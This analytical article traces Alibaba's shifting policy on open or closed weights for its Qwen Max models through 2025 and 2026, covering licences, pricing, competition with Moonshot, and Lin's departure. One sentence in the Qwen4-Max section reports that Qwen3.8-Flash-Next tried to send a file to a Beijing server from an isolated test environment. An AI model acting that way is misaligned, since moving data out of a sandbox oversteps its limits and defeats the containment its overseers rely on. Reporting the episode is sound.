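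Some complaints had less to do with closed weights. One Hacker News user called the billing for reasoning tokens "the real dealbreaker", because customers pay for however long the model reasons and can't predict it. At $6 per million output tokens, 2,000 tokens of reasoning cost about a cent and 20,000 cost 12 cents. Another user replied that you "just have to plan for the worst case", which would be 39 cents for Qwen3-Max's longest permitted output of about 65,500 tokens. A third user pointed out that OpenAI bills for hidden reasoning too. People who rent an open reasoning model from a hosting company have much the same problem. Another user wanted to test Qwen3-Max-Thinking but gave up on getting an API key because Alibaba Cloud's sign-up took too many steps. Closed weights made that worse, since there was no other company to sign up with.

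For most purposes the open models were a good substitute. Qwen3-235B-A22B performed about as well as Qwen3-Max in outside tests, and much of the research that needs weights uses small models because they are cheaper to experiment on. Researchers did lose the chance to study what changes when a model of the same design becomes four times larger, but that loss affects few people.

The claim about adoption is harder to judge because Alibaba did not publish how many people used Max. Open weights don't necessarily drive customers away from the developer's own service, though the evidence here is only one customer. A programmer in the Hacker News thread paid hundreds of dollars a month for Qwen3-Coder, a programming model from a family that Alibaba also published for free. This user insisted on Alibaba as the provider because it offered the longest context and cheaper reuse of earlier text.

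### Did Qwen3-Max break with an open tradition?

Open Source For You's *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Hits 1 Trillion Parameters But Drops Open Source Access* made the accusation most explicitly. It called the September 2025 preview "a departure from the lab's open source tradition" and a pivot "from open innovation to monetisation", but its only evidence for the change of strategy was the closed release itself. VentureBeat was milder, calling the missing open licence unfortunate and writing that developers would have to rely on the paid API "for now".

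The accusation is historically wrong, since the earlier Max models were closed too. In January 2025 SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Qwen2.5-Max was closed source, unlike the other Qwen models, but Tom's Guide's *Alibaba announces Qwen 2.5-Max to fight DeepSeek* called the same model "open-source". There was still confusion a year later, when Qwen3-Max-Thinking came out. A Hacker News user who couldn't find a download link asked whether Qwen was "no longer releasing their models", and got the reply "Max was always closed." Another asked whether keeping the strongest models closed was a new strategy, and was told "They have done this a long time."

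Still, people had reasons to expect the weights. Qwen had promised to open two Max models and had not said otherwise. Alibaba had then called all of Qwen3 open source, and in April even the largest model in the series was. The Qwen2.5 series, by contrast, had included hosted-only models. In July, Willison (2025) listed recent open models from Chinese companies and noted that Qwen's all had the Apache 2.0 licence. On the day of the Qwen3-Max preview, the newsletter Smol AI's *Open models are all you need?* still expected the weights "in short order". Keeping Qwen3-Max closed therefore broke with about five months of open releases and returned to Qwen's older practice. Readers who had only followed Qwen since the spring could easily mistake that for a new policy.

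The accusation fits the upgraded version of Qwen3-Coder better than it fits Qwen3-Max. On 24 September 2025, the day of Qwen3-Max's full release, Willison counted both in *Qwen3-VL* among "three new API-only closed-weight models" from Qwen. The other model translated speech and video in real time. Qwen had published the weights of Qwen3-Coder models only two months earlier, so Alibaba was closing the newest version of something it had been giving away. Willison reported this without complaint, and the critics of Qwen3-Max paid it little attention.

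Qwen also released a lot of open models that month, which is the strongest reply to the claim that it was abandoning openness. Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B*, covered two that came out a week after the Max preview. They had 80 billion parameters, only 3 billion of them active, and the team said that one came close to its 235-billion-parameter flagship. Later in September it published these:

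- Qwen3-VL, which processes images and video as well as text. The largest version had 235 billion parameters and beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on tests of operating a computer or phone from what is on the screen.
- Qwen3-Omni, which also takes in audio and can answer in speech. It set the best known results on 22 of 36 audio and audio-visual benchmarks.
- Qwen3Guard, a set of small models that check prompts and answers for unsafe content.

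*Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* judged that the open multimodal models offered developers more than Qwen3-Max did. If Alibaba was holding back its best work, it did not do so consistently. In February 2026 it released an open Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters, about 70% more than its previous largest open general-purpose model. Willison (2026), in *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, called Qwen3.5 "a truly remarkable family of open weight models" and described Lin as key to the team's open releases.

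Defenders can also point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept their best models closed and published far fewer open models than Qwen. This is a fair reply to critics who treated Alibaba as unusually secretive. It is a weaker reply to those who compared Qwen with what Alibaba had said about itself, or with other Chinese developers, since DeepSeek and Moonshot published their largest models.

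It is hard to tell how many people were unhappy, and nobody appears to have surveyed developers on the question. The Hugging Face request came from one person. The Hacker News post about Qwen3-Max-Thinking received nearly 500 points, but points measure interest in the news, not agreement with a complaint. At least four users there asked about the missing weights or regretted their absence, though most of the discussion was about other topics, such as the cost of long reasoning, how the model compared with Claude, and how well it could draw a pelican on a bicycle. McGuinness mentioned the restriction but still ranked Qwen among the world's top five AI labs.

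## Did the policy change after Lin left Alibaba in March 2026?

The policy changed more than once. In the spring after Lin left, Alibaba published much smaller models than before and kept its stronger ones on its own service. In August 2026 it released the weights of a Max model, which it had never done in Lin's time, though big companies that sell access to AI models needed a separate licence. The next Max model, in November, was closed again.

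| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February | Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | Open |
| April | Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Closed |
| 16 and 22 April | Qwen3.6, 35 and 27 billion parameters | Open |
| 20 May | Qwen3.7-Max | Closed |
| 12 August | Qwen3.8-Max, 2.4 trillion parameters | Open (text-only version), custom licence |
| 14 August | Qwen3.8, 27 billion parameters | Open, Apache 2.0 |
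| 16 November | Qwen4-Max, 2.4 trillion parameters | Closed |

### Lin's resignation

Lin announced his resignation in early March 2026, within days of the release of the last small Qwen3.5 models. News reports attributed his resignation to a reorganisation of the Qwen team, a lack of resources and pressure to make money from the models. Those reports relied largely on unnamed insiders, and Lin does not seem to have confirmed them. He also does not seem to have said anything since about whether Alibaba should publish its largest models.

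On 5 March Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told staff by email that the company would keep its open-source strategy. Alibaba already sold Max as a closed service under that strategy, so keeping every later Max model closed would not have broken this commitment.

If the reports of commercial pressure are right, that pressure could have both driven Lin out and led Alibaba to close more of its models, which makes it harder to attribute the closures to his absence.

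### A smaller open range in the spring

Alibaba released Qwen3.6-Plus in April 2026 only as a hosted service, and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview was also closed. Qwen's release log on GitHub lists two open Qwen3.6 models that month, the larger with 35 billion parameters. The largest open Qwen3.5 model, released in February, had more than 11 times as many.

Alibaba Cloud introduced Qwen3.7-Max at its summit in Hangzhou on 20 May, according to Digital Applied (2026). In one demonstration, the model spent 35 hours speeding up code for a chip that was not covered in its training, and the result ran about ten times faster than a standard version. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* described the closed release as part of a "shift from open to closed models". The article also noted that Alibaba had begun charging for Qwen Code, its command-line programming tool, and inferred that the company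 now prioritized revenue from its best models over their reach.

After Lin left, Alibaba stopped publishing a large open-weight model alongside its hosted-only Max and Plus models. Every earlier Max model was also closed, and Alibaba had already sold Qwen2.5-Plus as a hosted-only model in 2024.

Alibaba said it would keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes". Few developers could comfortably run a 397-billion-parameter model, but some wanted to. In *Autoresearching Apple's "LLM in a Flash" to run Qwen 397B locally*, Willison (2026) described how Dan Woods ran the February model on a MacBook with 48 gigabytes of memory. The model took up 120 gigabytes even when compressed, and it produced about 5.5 tokens a second, which is too slow for most work. Companies with servers did not have this problem.

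Developers on Hacker News noticed the change. After the user pretext posted *Qwen3.6-Plus* there, another user, Aurornis, wrote that most of the first reactions were angry and came from people who had not realised that Alibaba gave away smaller models "as advertising, not because they were feeling generous". Another user had no interest in "an inferior closed source weight from a geopolitical rival". A Canadian user preferred open weights but was happy to pay for a good Chinese coding service to avoid sending money to American companies. One commenter thought the closed release explained why people had been leaving the Qwen team. Another doubted that explanation because the team had made closed models before.

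The user mogili1 pointed out that rival hosts could undercut Alibaba on any large model it opened. The user cyanydeez still expected companies behind the leaders to open a large model now and then. A company that has already paid for training but attracted few customers loses little by publishing the weights, and doing so can hurt its competitors.

### The first open Max model

Alibaba opened the weights of a Max model four months after Lin left. It had promised them on the day the model launched, before it could know how well the service would sell, so poor sales were not the reason.

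Moonshot announced Kimi K3, then the largest and best-performing open model, on 17 July 2026. Two days later, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Alibaba launched the model on 3 August and said it would release the weights the next week, according to *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers* (Zhang, 2026).

Reports differ on the dates. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* puts the launch on 2 August, perhaps because it was still Sunday in America, and the release of both Qwen3.8 models' weights within a week. Qwen's own log shows that the Max weights came out on 12 August and those of the 27-billion-parameter model on 14 August.

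Alibaba does not seem to have explained why it made this Max model open when its predecessors were closed. *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* (Lv, 2026) attributes the change to competition. It says that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies had shown that cheap open models could win market share, and that Alibaba was giving up some profit from its API to gain influence over how people build AI agents. This is the reporter's interpretation, and the article does not quote Alibaba to support it, but test results make it plausible. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Qwen3.8-Max scored 58 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 60 for Kimi K3, and cost $1.13 per task, against $0.86. If Alibaba had kept Qwen3.8-Max closed, it would have been selling a model that was weaker and more expensive to use than Kimi K3, which people could download.

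The same index shows how quickly a closed model could lose its advantage. Qwen3.7-Max, Alibaba's paid flagship in May, scored 47. Less than three months later, on 14 August, Alibaba released a free, open 27-billion-parameter model that scored 52 and could run on a laptop.

The downloadable Max differed somewhat from the hosted version that Alibaba sold. According to Qwen's model card, the downloadable version handles only text, while the hosted one also accepts images and has built-in tools. The downloadable version always reasons before answering, but users can turn reasoning off in the hosted one. Its context window is 262,144 tokens by default, and users can extend it to about a million, the hosted version's default.

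The card also gives details that Alibaba had withheld for Qwen2.5-Max. The model has 512 experts in each MoE layer and uses 11 of them for each token, so 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion parameters are active. The full published weights take up about 4.89 terabytes, according to Vercel's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, a page for customers who rent access to the model. Holding them would take at least 62 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each, so almost nobody could run the model at home.

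In *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) called the release "a rather surprising turn of events" but thought the model performed worse than others of its size.

### Whom the Qwen3.8-Max licence binds

Alibaba used the Apache 2.0 licence for the 27-billion-parameter model but wrote its own for Max. The Max licence's main condition, described in Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026), is that a company needs a separate commercial licence if it runs a "Model as a Service" or "AI Work Assistant" business and its aggregate revenue exceeds $50 million in any 12 consecutive months.

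The revenue threshold could apply to the whole company or only to the service built on Qwen. Suppose a cloud company earns $1 billion a year and would earn $1 million of that from hosting Qwen3.8-Max. It would need Alibaba's agreement before starting only if the threshold applies to the whole company. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* applies it only to the service. The whole-company reading is more likely, because Forkast, Vercel and eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) all describe the revenue as the company's. A similar clause in the licence for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, explicitly counts the revenue of the company and its affiliates.

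Qwen defined both kinds of business in the licence for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a smaller model it published soon afterwards. Model as a Service means giving others access to a model, for use or fine-tuning, with meaningful control over what goes into it. An AI Work Assistant is a product mainly for coding or office work, and Qwen gives Alibaba's Qoder and QwenWork as examples. The definition leaves out single-purpose tools such as translators, and assistants for other purposes, such as shopping. Companies may also use the model internally without a separate licence. eWeek reports much the same exemptions for Max, so the definitions are probably similar.

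eWeek nevertheless concludes that "any truly successful enterprise eventually pays a toll", which is wrong given those exemptions. A bank with billions in revenue could run Qwen3.8-Max for its own staff without paying Alibaba. A large online shop could build a customer assistant on it, though a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue has to display the model's name. The companies that have to negotiate are those that compete with Alibaba Cloud or with its work software.

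The terms for Flash-Next are stricter than those for Max. They have no revenue threshold, so even a small hosting company needs Alibaba's permission to sell access to the model. If Alibaba had mainly worried about publishing its most powerful model, it would have put the stricter terms on Max.

Alibaba also planned to seek revenue-sharing deals with major users, according to The American Bazaar's *Alibaba plans revenue sharing for major users of Qwen AI model* (2026), published four days before the weights came out. Together with the licence, these deals would give Alibaba a way to earn money from an open Max model.

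Other Chinese developers were also tightening their licences. Brand and Lambert note that Moonshot required commercial agreements from companies running inference or fine-tuning services on Kimi K3, and that MiniMax required them above a revenue threshold. Google and Meta, meanwhile, had moved to Apache 2.0. Alibaba may have followed Moonshot both in opening the model and in its licence terms.

### Qwen4-Max closed again

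Alibaba opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November 2026 and made it generally available on 16 November, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). Like its predecessor, the model had 2.4 trillion parameters, but its new design used only 71 billion for each token. Alibaba cut the price by a quarter, to $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. On Alibaba's own test of office tasks, the average cost per task fell from $4.43 to $1.67.

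Alibaba did not release the weights for Max when it launched Qwen4. A post on the Korean PyTorch forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), notes that Qwen's launch announcement promised open releases of smaller Qwen4 models and did not mention weights for Max. TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* also reported that small and medium-sized models would follow. Alibaba does not appear to have released the Max weights by early December or given a reason. It could still release them, but in August it had announced its plans for the weights on launch day.

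Among the Max models, only Qwen3.8-Max had open weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) nevertheless contrasted Qwen4-Max with "earlier Qwen flagships", as if those had generally been open.

At the launch, Alibaba said it had removed training data that would improve the model's skill at cyberattacks, and had added training to reduce the risk of it helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A month earlier, the AI company Cohere had reported that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to send a file to a Beijing server from an isolated test environment. Alibaba did not connect such episodes with its decision, though they could make a company more cautious about publishing weights. It still planned to publish smaller models, the kind Cohere had complained about.

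### Lin, the business or the competitors?

Lin's departure explains little of this. Alibaba kept the Max models closed throughout his time as technical lead and opened one five months after he left. The best evidence that he made a difference is the sudden lack of large open models in April. Perhaps he had argued for them inside the company, and nobody else did after he left. But Alibaba would have planned Qwen3.6 at least partly while he was still there, and insiders credited Zhou Jingren, not Lin, with the open-source strategy.

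Competition best explains the timing in the summer. Alibaba could not have trained a 2.4-trillion-parameter model in the two days after Kimi K3 appeared, but it could have decided in the following two weeks to publish one. But similar pressure at other times did not have the same effect. Moonshot published Kimi K2 two months before Alibaba released Qwen3-Max as a closed model. Moonshot also published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), less than two weeks before Qwen4-Max.

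Alibaba may open its flagship only when it believes an open rival is ahead. In November it said that Qwen4-Max outperformed K3.1 Pro at coding (Deccan Chronicle, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, 2026), so it may have thought it had a model worth selling again. Its published results were less clear-cut. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 and Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2.

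The business explanation fits the August licence best, because the restrictions fall on companies that would compete with Alibaba for paying customers. It also fits the closed releases before and after. But it would fit almost any decision, because Alibaba could hope to make money either by selling a closed Max or by using an open one to attract customers to its cloud. Commercial interest alone therefore cannot explain why Alibaba chose an open release in August and a closed one in November.
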